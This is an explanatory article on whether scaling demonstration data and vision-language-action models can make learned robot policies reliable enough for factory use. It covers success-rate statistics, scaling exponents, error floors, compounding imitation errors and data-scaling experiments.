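# Whether more training data and robot foundation models bring robots to production reliability

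## Learned robot policies and what production reliability means

In robot learning, a machine acquires a skill from data. A conventional industrial robot instead repeats a motion that an engineer programmed in advance, which works as long as the parts arrive in the same place. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) gives the example of a FANUC arm that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times. Robots that follow such scripts, or that a person steers remotely, still make up the large majority of industrial robots in service. Much of their reliability comes from the factory around them, which engineers have arranged so that very little varies.

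A learned robot runs a policy, a program (nowadays a neural network) that turns camera images and other sensor readings into movements. Because the policy computes each movement from the current images instead of following a preprogrammed motion, the robot can reach for a bag in a new position. But nobody can tell by inspecting the network which arrangements of bags will make the robot miss. Learned robots now complete many tasks in tests, but a production line needs failures to be rare over thousands of consecutive cycles, and it is unclear whether more data and larger models will make the robots that reliable.

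### From demonstrations to a running policy

Training usually starts with demonstrations. A demonstration is a recording of a person doing the task once, either by remote-controlling the robot (teleoperation) or by using a hand-held or worn device. It contains the sensor readings and the person's movement at each moment. Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce those movements. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* describes a simple method for teaching a single skill, in which someone teleoperates the robot through the task hundreds of times and a model learns from the recordings.

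Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write the policy as a probability distribution π(Aₜ | oₜ). The observation oₜ bundles the camera images at time t, an instruction in words and the robot's readings of its own joints. Aₜ is a chunk of the next H actions, which the robot carries out before or while the network computes more. Behavior cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, adjusts the network's parameters θ so that the demonstrated actions become as probable as possible:

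maximise Σ log π_θ(Aₜ | oₜ), summed over every moment of every demonstration.

That sum does not measure whether the task succeeded, so a policy can match the recorded movements closely and still drop the part. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, cite a comparison of six versions of a policy for Google's robots in which low action error correlated only weakly with real-world success (0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Measuring a policy's reliability requires running the robot and counting how often it succeeds.

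Researchers used to train a separate policy for each robot and task. Most now start with a robot foundation model, a large model first trained on broad data (pretraining) and then adapted. The most common type is the vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes images and an instruction and outputs robot actions. It usually builds on a model already trained on images and text from the web. By Kadam and Parsa's count, most recent VLAs have 3 to 7 billion parameters. The company Physical Intelligence trained its model π0 on about 10,000 hours of data from teleoperated robots, while NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 used 20,000 hours of video filmed from a person's viewpoint.

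Post-training is the further training that follows pretraining, on a particular robot, task or body of experience. By default it means more behavior cloning on new demonstrations. A policy can also learn from experience, using data from its own attempts to improve through reinforcement learning (training on how well the attempts turned out) or human corrections. In fleet learning, many working robots pool their experience to improve a shared policy.

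A packaging job at a Siemens factory in Erlangen, Germany, illustrates the labor involved. In *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task*, Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) adapted π0.5, a successor of π0, to pick a transparent accessory bag from a heap and tuck it into a cardboard box so that the lid would close flat. They spent the first phase in a laboratory mock-up, where they looked for a way to do the task that operators could teleoperate consistently. People shake such a bag to settle its contents, but the team left out the shaking, partly because the model has no memory and therefore performs poorly on repetitive motions.

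Zhu and colleagues had about two weeks on the factory floor. They recorded 693 demonstrations of an easy version of the task, with fewer bags and settled contents, then 199 in which the robot also had to reposition bags, then 1,401 under full production conditions. Another 242 covered recovery from failed grasps and similar errors. The demonstrations totaled roughly ten hours, a small fraction of the data used in pretraining. After each round the team fine-tuned and tested the model, and they required 70 percent success before making the task harder. In the final system, a computer in the work cell calculated the next chunk of actions while the arms were still executing the current one, which the team found critical for smooth and accurate motion. The final success rates still fell short of their expectations. In 65 percent of the failed attempts, some of the bag's contents stayed on top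 of the product.

### What a success rate counts

A trial is one attempt at a task. The success rate is the share of trials that succeed, and the failure rate is one minus that share. People can disagree about whether a trial succeeded. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in which a robot poured ice from a cup into a sink, hesitated on the way back, and tipped the cup over while setting it down. Two of the three authors present scored the trial as a failure, and the third scored it as a success.

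Retries also make success rates harder to interpret. Gao and colleagues point out that a 90 percent success rate with retries is a weaker result than 90 percent at the first attempt. Time limits matter for the same reason, since a robot with unlimited time can keep trying until it succeeds. The Siemens team allowed one minute per bag. The number of stages in a task matters too. If a robot completes each stage of a five-stage job 99 percent of the time, it finishes the whole job only about 95 percent of the time.

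Test conditions can matter more than any of this. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested two shirt-folding policies with the shirt in five starting arrangements. Both policies always succeeded from three of the arrangements and mostly failed from a fourth. Overall, they scored 72 and 80 percent. An evaluator who happened to test one policy on the easy arrangements and the other on the hard ones would have concluded that one was clearly better. A success rate from familiar conditions is also no substitute for an out-of-distribution test, which uses objects, places or conditions that were absent from training.

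Production reliability also depends on how often a person has to intervene by correcting, resetting or taking over from the robot. In most laboratory tests a person resets the workspace between trials, but on a production line each cycle starts from whatever the last one left behind. In early experiments for *Habilis-β* (2026), the company Tommoro Robotics found that policies with high single-trial success could deteriorate rapidly when they ran repeatedly. It therefore ran its robots for an hour at a stretch and recorded an intervention whenever a cycle overran its time limit or an operator stopped the machine. On a humanoid's logistics task, the company's own model succeeded in 82.7 percent of attempts but needed an intervention every 137 seconds on average, or about 26 times in the hour.

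### Nines on a production line

Engineers count high reliability in nines. Two nines means 99 percent, three means 99.9 percent, and each further nine cuts failures tenfold. On a line with a 30-second cycle, a robot makes 120 attempts an hour, so on average it fails once every 50 minutes at two nines and about once every 8 hours at three.

| Success rate | Nines | Failures per hour | One failure every |
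|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 12 | 5 minutes |
| 99% | 2 | 1.2 | 50 minutes |
| 99.9% | 3 | 0.12 | 8.3 hours |
| 99.99% | 4 | 0.012 | 83 hours |

At 99.9% reliability, a single robot fails about once per eight-hour shift, which one attendant could easily handle. A hundred such robots together fail about every five minutes, so the reliability a plant needs depends partly on how many robots each attendant looks after. It also depends on how much each failure disrupts production. A robot that drops a bag and picks it up again loses a few seconds, but a misplaced part can halt everything downstream.

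Rivière and Denain put the reliability needed for warehouse picking at over 99 percent, which roboticists they interviewed believe working systems already exceed. They think a household robot that folds laundry and cleans would open a large consumer market at anything above 90 percent, even at a price of around $20,000.

A more detailed specification comes from a car plant. In 2025, a humanoid robot from Figure AI loaded sheet-metal parts onto a welding fixture at BMW's factory in Spartanburg, South Carolina, a task that BMW Group calls particularly demanding in speed and accuracy. According to Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, each cycle could take at most 84 seconds, including 37 seconds for loading. The robot was supposed to place all three parts correctly in more than 99 percent of cycles per shift, with no human interventions during the shift.

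The intervention target is about forty times stricter than the placement target. A ten-hour shift holds about 430 such cycles, so a 99 percent success rate allows about four failed cycles per shift. (All three parts have to be right, so each placement must succeed about 99.7 percent of the time, if the placements fail independently.) For nine shifts out of ten to pass without an intervention, no more than about one cycle in 4,000 may need help, which means about 99.975 percent of cycles must run without it.

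### How many trials a claim needs

Robotics papers often report ten or twenty trials per task, which is enough to tell a working policy from a broken one but not much else. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, puts the 95 percent confidence interval, the usual margin for chance, at about 19 points either way when a policy scores near 90 percent in ten trials. A hundred trials narrow it to about 6 points. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) recommends about 100 real trials to measure a single success rate, which estimates it to within ten points in the worst case. Comparing policies takes more trials. Gao and colleagues calculate that distinguishing a 60 percent policy from a 70 percent one requires about 356 trials of each.

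For production claims the simplest case is a test without any failures. Suppose the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent. The chance of n successes in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for p gives the largest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The statistician Hanley explained it for medical use in 1983, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* later recommended it to surgeons, who might otherwise assume an operation was safe because nothing had gone wrong yet. After 20 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 13.9 percent, and after 50 it could be 5.8 percent. Showing that a robot succeeds 99.9 percent of the time takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, or 25 hours at 30 seconds each. Showing 99.99 percent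 takes 30,000 trials, or 250 hours. If the robot fails once, the number of trials needed to show 99.9 percent rises from 3,000 to about 4,700.

In practice, a developer who wants to prove 99.9 percent reliability with 3,000 failure-free trials needs a robot that is well above 99.9 percent. A robot whose true success rate is exactly 99.9 percent gets through 3,000 trials without a failure only about 5 percent of the time, while one at 99.99 percent does so about 74 percent of the time.

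All of this holds only if the developer fixes the number of trials beforehand. A robot that fails once in a hundred attempts will take, on average, about 5,500 attempts, or 46 hours of work, to produce 400 successes in a row. Someone who applied the rule to that run alone would conclude that the failure rate is below 0.75 percent, when it is actually 1 percent. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) describes a sequential test for comparing policies that lets the evaluator stop once there is enough evidence, with up to 70 percent fewer trials than a standard fixed-size test. But the evaluator has to choose the stopping procedure before seeing the results.

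It is harder to ensure that the outcomes of cycles are independent on a working line. Gao and colleagues warn that a shared setup, a shared operator or continuous operation can make outcomes correlated. Three thousand cycles with one gripper and one delivery of parts may be weak evidence of how the robot will handle the next delivery. If failures come in clusters, for example because of a worn gripper pad or a badly packed crate, a day with no failures can be followed by a day with many. Gao and colleagues suggest treating whole runs or sites as the unit of analysis, which leaves far fewer data points than counting each cycle.

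A bound on the failure rate applies only to the conditions tested, however many trials it is based on. One of the shirt-folding policies that Kress-Gazit and colleagues studied succeeded in 13 of 20 trials from four starting arrangements. When the team tested it again from the same four arrangements after the laboratory had been reorganised, it failed all 8 trials.

### The question in exact terms

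Take a stated task, with its conditions, time limit and rule on interventions. Let N be the amount of training data and ε the failure rate. A simple way to describe progress is

ε(N) = ε₀ + c · N^(−α),

where c is a constant. The scaling exponent α says how fast failures fall as data grows. The term ε₀ is the error floor, a failure rate that more data of the same kind cannot reduce. If ε₀ is zero, the second term is a pure power law and every further nine is a matter of paying for enough data. If ε₀ is one percent, no quantity of the same data will ever bring the robot to three nines.

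Whether data and larger models can bring robots to production reliability therefore depends on how large α is on real tasks and whether ε₀ is below what the factory requires. Larger pretrained models, or data from the robots' own attempts, might change either number. Estimates of α and ε₀ also need to be identified as coming from familiar conditions or an out-of-distribution test, because the values may differ between the two.

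## What theory says about the cost of each further nine

If the error floor ε₀ is zero, the failure rate is c · N^(−α), and the price of a further nine follows from a short calculation. Suppose N₁ demonstrations give some failure rate and N₂ demonstrations give a tenth of it. Dividing one formula by the other gives

10 = (N₂ / N₁)^α, and therefore N₂ / N₁ = 10^(1/α).

The constant c cancels out, so each further nine multiplies the required data by the same factor. The amount of new data still grows each time, because the factor applies to a larger dataset.

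| Scaling exponent α | Data multiplier per nine | Demonstrations for 99.9%, if 1,000 give 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100,000 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 10 million |
| 0.25 | 10,000 | 100 billion |

At one minute each, 10 million demonstrations take about 83 working years of 2,000 hours, which a large company could pay for. At the same rate, 100 billion take more than 800,000 working years.

Statistical learning theory gives some guidance on which exponents to expect, and *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (Novikov, 2026) collects the classical results. Worst-case bounds for a learner that picks from a limited family of rules give α = 0.5, rising to about 1 if one of those rules makes no errors. If the only assumption is that the right answer varies smoothly with the inputs, α = 2s/(2s + d), where s measures the smoothness and d is the number of input dimensions. With s = 2 and d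 = 20, α is 1/6, so each further nine takes a million times as much data. Camera images have far more than 20 dimensions, but deep networks avoid the worst of this slowdown because the functions they have to learn are built from simpler ones. *The Curse of Precision* (Xu, Xu et al., 2026) measured exponents from 0.06 to 0.72 in simulated precision tasks, depending on the task and the tolerance.

### Three curves that look alike up to 95 percent

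A developer who has measured success at a few data sizes still has to guess how the curve continues. Three guesses are common: the failure rate may follow a pure power law, it may follow a power law that flattens onto an error floor, or the success rate may rise by a fixed number of points each time the data grows by a given factor (a straight line against the logarithm of N). The table gives an invented example of each. The pure power law has an exponent of α = 0.5, the curve with a floor has ε₀ = 2 percent and an exponent of 0.61, and the straight line gains 11 points with every fourfold increase in data.

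| Demonstrations | Pure power law | With a 2% floor | Linear in log N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 60% | 64% |
| 400 | 80% | 82% | 75% |
| 1,600 | 90% | 91% | 86% |
| 6,400 | 95% | 95% | 97% |
| 25,600 | 97.5% | 96.7% | 100% |
| 102,400 | 98.8% | 97.4% | 100% |
| 16 million | 99.9% | 98.0% | 100% |

In the first four rows, the power law stays within 5 points of both the straight line and the curve with a floor. A hundred trials per row leave a margin of error of 4 to 10 points, so ordinary testing would have trouble telling the three apart. Beyond 95 percent, their predictions differ widely. The straight line reaches 100 percent at about 9,300 demonstrations, so it can only describe the middle of a curve. The power law reaches three nines after 16 million demonstrations, and the curve with a floor never reaches two.

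The floor is also hard to detect. Even at 25,600 demonstrations, it lowers the success rate by only 0.8 percentage points, and detecting that reliably would take over 3,000 trials. A smooth rise from 60 to 95 percent is therefore weak evidence about whether the robot can reach 99.9 percent, even when a power law fits the data well.

### Where error floors come from

Some floors exist because the policy's inputs lack information it needs. If two situations produce identical camera images but call for different movements, the policy cannot distinguish them, however many demonstrations it is trained on. In a simulated task where a robot arm inserts a peg into a hole, Xu and colleagues estimated the tightest clearance the system could handle with any amount of data. The limit was 2.35 mm with a camera on the robot's wrist and 3.85 mm without that camera.

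Inconsistent demonstrations can have a similar effect. Hutter (2021) shows in *Learning Curve Theory* that when the recorded answers are noisy, a learner's error settles at the level of the noise instead of falling to zero. A robot can sometimes tolerate this. If one operator approaches a bag from the left and another from the right, a policy that picks either side will do fine, while one that averages the two will miss. The problem is worse when the demonstrator acts on something the policy cannot observe. The demonstrator in the peg task was a script that at first made two small corrective moves at the mouth of the hole. It succeeded about 98 percent of the time at 5 mm clearance, but the images did not make clear when to correct and when to push. Xu and colleagues then switched to a script that pushed straight in. It succeeded only about half the time, and they kept only its successes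 as training data. The limit fell from 2.35 to 1.27 mm. The study was done entirely in simulation, where discarding thousands of failed demonstrations takes almost no effort.

Hardware variation also sets a floor on the failure rate. A worn gripper pad or a slightly different motor makes the same command produce a different movement, and data pooled from many robots teaches the policy an average response that may suit none of them exactly. The policy can learn to compensate if these differences show up in a sensor reading, but otherwise they remain as noise.

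The size of the network can also limit success. In another of Xu and colleagues' tasks, rolling a ball to a target, the success rate stayed low and barely depended on the amount of data until they enlarged the network.

All of these floors belong to a particular setup, so a new camera or a cleaner way of demonstrating can lower them.

### How small imitation errors grow over a task

The exponents above describe how well a learner predicts single answers. A robot makes hundreds of decisions in a row, and each one changes what its cameras see next. Demonstrations mostly show situations that a competent person gets into, so a small mistake can put the robot in a situation that no demonstration covers, where its next action is more likely to be wrong too.

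*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) bounds how much errors can compound when a policy imitates a demonstrator. Let δ be the chance that the policy picks a different action from the demonstrator at a typical moment of a demonstration, and let T be the number of steps in the task. A mistake at one step can spoil all the remaining steps, which adds up to about δT²/2 bad steps over the task. The theorem bounds the average number of extra bad steps, compared with the demonstrator, by δT². For a ten-second task with ten decisions a second and δ = 0.01 percent, the bound is one extra bad step per attempt, against 0.01 if errors never led to further errors.

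The theorem assumes only that each step's penalty is between 0 and 1 and that δ is measured in the situations the demonstrator visits. It does not assume that the robot can recover from a mistake, so its bound is too high for a robot that can pick a dropped bag up again. The square also comes from counting bad steps. If only the outcome of the trial matters, the policy can do worse than the demonstrator only in trials where it departs from what the demonstrator would do, so its extra failure rate is at most δT, or 1 percent in the example. Guaranteeing 0.1 percent this way would require δ to be ten times smaller.

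One remedy is to collect data in the situations the policy itself reaches. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced an algorithm called DAgger (dataset aggregation) that does this. It trains a policy on demonstrations, runs it, and asks the expert for the right action in each situation the policy reached. It then adds these answers to the dataset, retrains on all the data, and repeats. With DAgger, the extra cost grows as u · T · δ plus a constant, where δ is the error in the situations the policy itself reaches and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over right afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is a small constant and the quadratic growth disappears. If one wrong action can ruin the task, u can be as large as T and the guarantee is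 no better than before.

Robots meet these conditions only in part. The proof requires a strongly convex training objective, which has a single minimum, and neural networks do not have one. It also requires an expert who can give the right action for any situation on request. The original experiments used a racing game and Super Mario Bros., and in the Mario experiment a planning program supplied the correct actions. A person watching a robot arm cannot easily state the correct joint movement ten times a second, so in practice people take control and demonstrate the correction, as a later section describes.

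Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that plain behavior cloning can do much better than the 2010 bound suggests. They analysed the log-probability objective from the previous section and compared whole attempts instead of single steps. When the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation, the chance that policy and demonstrator ever disagree during an attempt is the same whichever of them is driving. An error measured on demonstrations therefore carries over to the robot's own attempts without any extra factor for length. The shortfall relative to the demonstrator is at most

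8R · log(2|Π| / p) / N, with probability at least 1 − p,

where R is the largest total reward (1 if only success counts) and |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from. Task length does not appear. The shortfall falls as 1/N, so α = 1 and each nine costs ten times the data. If the demonstrator's choices are partly random, the rate drops to 1/√N in general, so α = 0.5 and each nine costs a hundred times the data.

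Two of the assumptions fit robots well, since success gives a bounded reward and current policies use one network for every step of the task. The most important assumption, that some policy in the family reproduces the demonstrator exactly, may not hold for human demonstrators. Foster and colleagues guaranteed it in their experiments by training a neural network as the expert and giving the imitator the same architecture. The shortfall then hardly changed with task length for a simulated walking figure and an Atari game. A human demonstrator may respond to feeling the contents of a bag shift or to remembering the last attempt, and a policy that sees only camera images might not be able to reproduce that behavior. If even the best available policy errs at some rate per step, more data can't remove that error, and the basic version of the theorem multiplies it by the task length. An irreducible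 error of 0.001 percent per step over 300 steps could mean a failure rate of at least 0.3 percent, which is too high for three nines. Because the shortfall is measured relative to the demonstrator, operators who fail once in 200 cycles set a target of 99.5 percent success, unless someone filters out their failures.

The formula also doesn't give a useful estimate of the absolute amount of data needed. A model with 3 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each can represent so many policies that the bound is uninformative for fewer than about 270 billion demonstrations. Real robots learn from thousands of demonstrations, so the useful part of the theorem is the exponent.

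Robot actions raise a further problem because they are continuous. Foster and colleagues' argument applies only if the policy matches the demonstrator's action exactly most of the time, which is possible for a button press but not for a joint angle. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, studied the case where every action is slightly off. They constructed systems in which the demonstrator is smooth and consistent and disturbances die out by themselves. Even there, any method that learns from demonstrations alone and produces a smooth policy with no memory and at most a fixed amount of added randomness can end up, over T steps, with an error of at least 1.05^T times the error on the demonstrations, up to a cap. Over 100 steps that is a factor of about 130.

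The proof uses two systems whose demonstrations look identical because the systems differ only in how they respond to a push in a direction the demonstrations never explore. A correction that steadies one system destabilises the other, and the learner cannot know which one it has. When the team trained policies on such a system, the policies performed worse in use as training went on, even as their error on held-out demonstrations fell.

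Most current robot policies are not simple in this sense, so the theorem does not cover them. In the team's simulations, executing several actions as a chunk, as the models in the previous section do, stopped the exponential growth in errors. Policies that generate actions by diffusion (starting from random noise and refining it step by step) also did better than plain behavior cloning. The team also proved that plain behavior cloning is safe if the demonstrations spread widely enough around the usual path and the demonstrator reliably corrects disturbances. This is a reason to record deliberate recoveries, as the Siemens team did. But chunking offers no guarantee where the physics is unstable, such as when a robot balances a slender part. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that errors can then double at every step, whatever kind of policy the learner uses. These worst-case results do not show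 that ordinary pick-and-place work behaves this way.

For a task of fixed length, compounding mostly raises the constant c without changing the exponent. Each further nine still requires 10^(1/α) times as much data, but the initial failure rate can be far higher. If compounding multiplies failures by 130 and α is 0.5, the robot needs about 17,000 times as much data to reach the same success rate as it would without compounding.

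### Rare situations

There is a simpler reason to expect small exponents. Hutter's model strips learning down to memorization. Situation i comes up with probability pᵢ, and the learner gets it right if it has seen that situation before. The failure rate after N examples is then the chance that the next situation is new:

ε(N) = Σ pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)^N.

If there are m equally likely situations, the chance that the next one is missing from N demonstrations is roughly e^(−N/m). Each further nine then takes the same number of additional demonstrations, about 2.3 × m. With 1,000 situations that is 2,300 demonstrations per nine, so production reliability would take little data.

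Real variation usually has a long tail, with a few very common situations and many rare ones. After N examples the learner has seen most situations more common than one in N, and the remaining failures come from rarer ones. If the i-th most common situation has a probability proportional to i^(−(1+a)), the sum becomes a power law with exponent α = a/(1 + a), which is always below 1. Each further nine takes a hundred times as much data for a = 1, and ten thousand times as much for a = 1/3. Novikov derives the same formula and notes that researchers had already found it in debugging, assembly and repair work. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) obtains the same exponent for deep networks that classify structured data, so the result is not limited to memorization.

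Suppose that in the Erlangen packaging job, one bag in 5,000 arrives with a torn corner that the gripper cannot hold in the usual way. The 1,401 demonstrations recorded under full production conditions would have had about a 24 percent chance of including any such bag. Five unrelated problems, each that rare, would together cause one failure in every 1,000 bags, which is the most that 99.9 percent reliability allows. If a robot already succeeds 99 percent of the time, about 99 in every 100 new demonstrations of ordinary work cover situations it can already handle.

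The model leaves out generalization, as both Hutter and Novikov acknowledge. A policy that has learned to handle crumpled bags may cope with a torn one it has never seen, so the number of distinct situations is smaller than it looks. Pretraining on broad data might shrink it further. The model also measures data with a single number, N, which doesn't capture the importance of variety. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) reports steady gains from new objects and places, but little from more demonstrations of the same ones.

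Factories can also reduce errors by removing variation. When the number of possible situations is finite, the error eventually stops following a power law and falls exponentially, which is much faster. Hutter found this with the words of a single book, where the error fell faster than the fitted power law once most of the words had appeared. Fixtures, standard packaging and controlled lighting similarly reduce the number of rare situations a robot encounters, but they also remove some of the reason for using a learned robot.

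### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led self-driving at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, described progress in reliability as a "march of nines" in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. "Every single nine is the same amount of work," he said. A demo that works 90 percent of the time has only the first nine. Karpathy recalled that the team got through two or three more in his roughly five years at Tesla.

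At first sight this contradicts the power law, under which each nine needs many times more data than the last. The two agree if the data grows exponentially. Suppose the amount of data multiplies by G every year. After t years the failure rate is proportional to G^(−αt), so the robot gains

α · log₁₀ G nines per year,

which is constant. With α = 0.5 and ten times more data every year, a nine takes two years. If the data only doubles each year, a nine takes 6.6 years. Two or three nines in five years would fit α = 0.5 if Tesla's data grew between 6 and 16 times a year. A company whose operators record demonstrations at a steady rate gets no such march, because at α = 0.5 each nine takes about a hundred times as long as the one before.

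Karpathy was talking about work, though, which includes finding and fixing individual failures as well as collecting data. If engineers must diagnose 100 failures to gain each nine, their effort is the same every time, but the robots need 10,000 cycles to produce those failures at 99 percent reliability, 100,000 at 99.9 percent and a million at 99.99 percent. At 30 seconds per cycle, a million cycles take one robot nearly a year of nonstop operation, or a hundred robots three and a half days. Equal work per nine can therefore mean equal time per nine, provided that the fleet grows about tenfold with each one. A tenfold increase in cycles per nine is also what α = 1 implies, and most of the exponents above imply a much larger increase. This is one reason to train on a robot's own failures instead of on more ordinary demonstrations.

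The claim is Karpathy's recollection about cars, and he was unsure of the number of nines. Patel objected that much of the decade went into basic perception and common sense, which pretrained models now supply from the start. Karpathy answered that it is unclear how much of this the models supply.

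## Experiments that vary demonstrations, settings and precision

Researchers measure α by training the same kind of policy on datasets of several sizes and counting how often each policy fails. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin et al., 2024) set the pattern for these experiments on real robots. Lin and colleagues recorded over 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers and ran more than 15,000 trials on a real arm.

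### New places and new objects

The two main tasks were pouring from a capped bottle into a mug and setting a computer mouse on its pad. For each task, the team recorded about 120 demonstrations in each of 32 places, with a different object in every place. They trained policies on 1 to 32 of these environment-object pairs, then tested them in eight new places with new objects. The testers ran the policies in shuffled order without knowing which was which.

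The gap to a perfect score fell roughly as a power law in the number of pairs. For the mouse task, it shrank from 0.88 with one pair to 0.08 with 32. Extra demonstrations in the same places stopped helping at about 50 per pair, or 400 in total for 8 pairs, 800 for 16 and 1,600 for 32. In a separate test with 16 places and four objects in each, the mouse score was 0.66 with 800 demonstrations and 0.63 with 6,400. That looks like an error floor, which data from new places lowered.

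Lin and colleagues then tried 32 pairs with 50 demonstrations each on two further tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger. Four people recorded the data for both tasks in one afternoon. Across all four tasks, the policies succeeded in 85 to 92.5 percent of trials in new places. Each rate comes from 40 trials, so a measured 92.5 percent could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 80 to 98 percent.

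The study's raw scores give exponents (α) between 0.47 and 0.84, depending on the task and on whether the places, the objects or both were new. Cutting the remaining gap to a tenth would take 10^(1/α) times as many different settings, which is 15 to 140 times as many for these exponents.

For the mouse task with both new places and new objects, α is 0.68. The team predicted from this fit that a score of 0.99 would require 1,191 pairs, and left testing the prediction to future work. At 50 demonstrations per pair, that is about 60,000 in total. Four people working at the pace of that afternoon could record them in fewer than 40 afternoons, if they could find 1,191 different places and mice.

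Nobody appears to have published such a test. The closest is *RoboPocket* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which used a smartphone mounted on a gripper to record 1,600 demonstrations of the same mouse task across 64 pairs. Performance in new settings again followed a power law, with correlations of −0.96 and −0.88. This doubles the range of the evidence, but the prediction is still a factor of 19 beyond it.

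The prediction also depends on how the line is fitted. It is based on six points that do not follow a straight line. Going from 16 to 32 pairs cut the gap from 0.21 to 0.08, a much steeper drop than the fitted line shows. A line through only the three largest datasets reaches 0.99 at about 180 pairs. If the error has a floor above 0.01, no number of pairs would be enough, and the team decided that six points were too few to estimate a floor.

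Even a confirmed prediction wouldn't establish 99 percent reliability, because the score measures the share of possible points earned, not the share of trials that succeed. Testers gave each step of a trial 0 to 3 points. Success on the mouse task requires full marks for the grasp and at least two points for the placement. A robot that shoves the mouse a long way before grasping it, then places it perfectly, earns five points out of six but still fails. An average score of 0.99 on this task could therefore mean a failure rate anywhere from 0 to 6 percent. In the results, towel folding had the highest score (0.95) but succeeded less often than unplugging the charger, which had the lowest (0.887).

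Later work supports the finding that variety matters more than quantity. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared three pretraining sets of equal size drawn from one large collection. Pretraining on a set with few scenes gave an average score of 0.33 on four real tasks, and pretraining on only the most relevant tasks gave 0.36. A random sample from every task gave 0.46, although it contained fewer examples of the skills that the tests required. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 100,000 to a million helped less, raising the score from 0.47 to 0.58, and the fitted curve has an exponent of only 0.08.

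The training data also has to vary in the right ways. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), training on up to 16 scenes with a single object raised success in new scenes by 31 to 36.5 points, but the gain did not carry over to new objects. Some kinds of variation take a great deal of data to cover. In *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization* (2025), going from 100 to 10,000 training environments raised success under changed camera viewpoints only from 27 to 43 percent. This means the failure rate fell with the number of environments as a power law with an exponent of about 0.05, so a factory would do better to fix the camera in place than to collect more data.

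### Tighter tolerances

A production line usually keeps the place and the parts fixed and demands precision instead. Xu and colleagues studied this case in *The Curse of Precision*. Besides the simulated peg and ball tasks from the previous section, they had a robot stack two slender blocks, and they varied how much error each task tolerated. They trained over 100 policies with one algorithm, a diffusion policy, and for each tolerance they fitted the line

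log(1 − SR) = a · log(N) + b.

SR is the success rate and N is the number of demonstrations. The slope a is the negative of the scaling exponent (a = −α), and b sets the height of the line. The logarithms are natural, and the formula assumes no error floor.

For peg insertion, the fits imply the following costs.

| Clearance | a | Data multiplier per nine | Demonstrations for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
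| 10 mm | −0.72 | 25 | 28,000 |
| 7 mm | −0.58 | 53 | 100,000 |
| 6 mm | −0.49 | 110 | 470,000 |
| 5 mm | −0.35 | 720 | 2.3 million |
| 4 mm | −0.19 | 180,000 | 220 million |

At 10 mm, 99 percent success would take about 700,000 demonstrations and 99.9 percent about 17 million. A simulator could perhaps generate that many, but at 4 mm even 99 percent success would take too many. The other tasks were no easier. Stacking blocks had an exponent of 0.26 at the loosest tolerance, so each tenfold cut in the failure rate would require 7,000 times as much data.

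A second formula describes how much data a fixed success rate requires as the tolerance tightens:

log(N) = m / (P − c) + n.

P is the tolerance in millimetres, which for the peg is the clearance around it. n sets how much data the task needs when the tolerance is very loose, and m sets how quickly that amount rises as P shrinks. c (unrelated to the c in the earlier power law) is the tolerance at which the required data becomes infinite. For 50 percent success at peg insertion, m is 8.59, n is 7.62 and c is 2.35 mm, so the formula gives about 6,300 demonstrations at 10 mm, 370,000 at 4 mm and 1.1 billion at 3 mm.

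A single value of c fitted the curves for 50, 70 and 90 percent success, so c limits how tight the tolerance can be and doesn't set a minimum failure rate. According to the fits, enough data can produce any success rate if the clearance is wider than c, but no amount of data can produce even a low one if it is narrower.

A wrist camera and a more direct demonstration script each lowered this limit, the script to 1.27 mm (see the previous section). The limit c fell even lower, to 1.00 mm, when the parts varied only in position and no longer in size and orientation. Factories use fixtures to remove this kind of variation.

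Such changes can help far more than extra data. Xu and colleagues do not report m and n for the altered systems, but if both stayed the same, the better script would cut the demonstrations needed for 50 percent success at 3 mm from 1.1 billion to about 290,000.

The exact numbers are less reliable than the pattern. Each point in the fits comes from one training run, so it reflects chance variation in training as well as the effect of the data. The success rates are averages of the three best evaluations during training, which makes them somewhat too high. Each rate is based on 300 trials. A policy with a 99 percent success rate fails about three of them, too few to distinguish it from a policy with a 98 percent rate.

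Most of the figures that matter for production are also extrapolations. The dataset sizes the team lists as examples range from 200 to 2,000 demonstrations. Some of the peg runs must have used more, since the line for 6 mm predicts no success below about 4,300, but 700,000 is far larger than either number. The second formula was fitted to only five clearances for the peg, and its data requirements come from the first set of fitted lines, not from direct measurement. The two formulas' estimates of the data needed for 50 percent success at 4 mm differ by a factor of eight.

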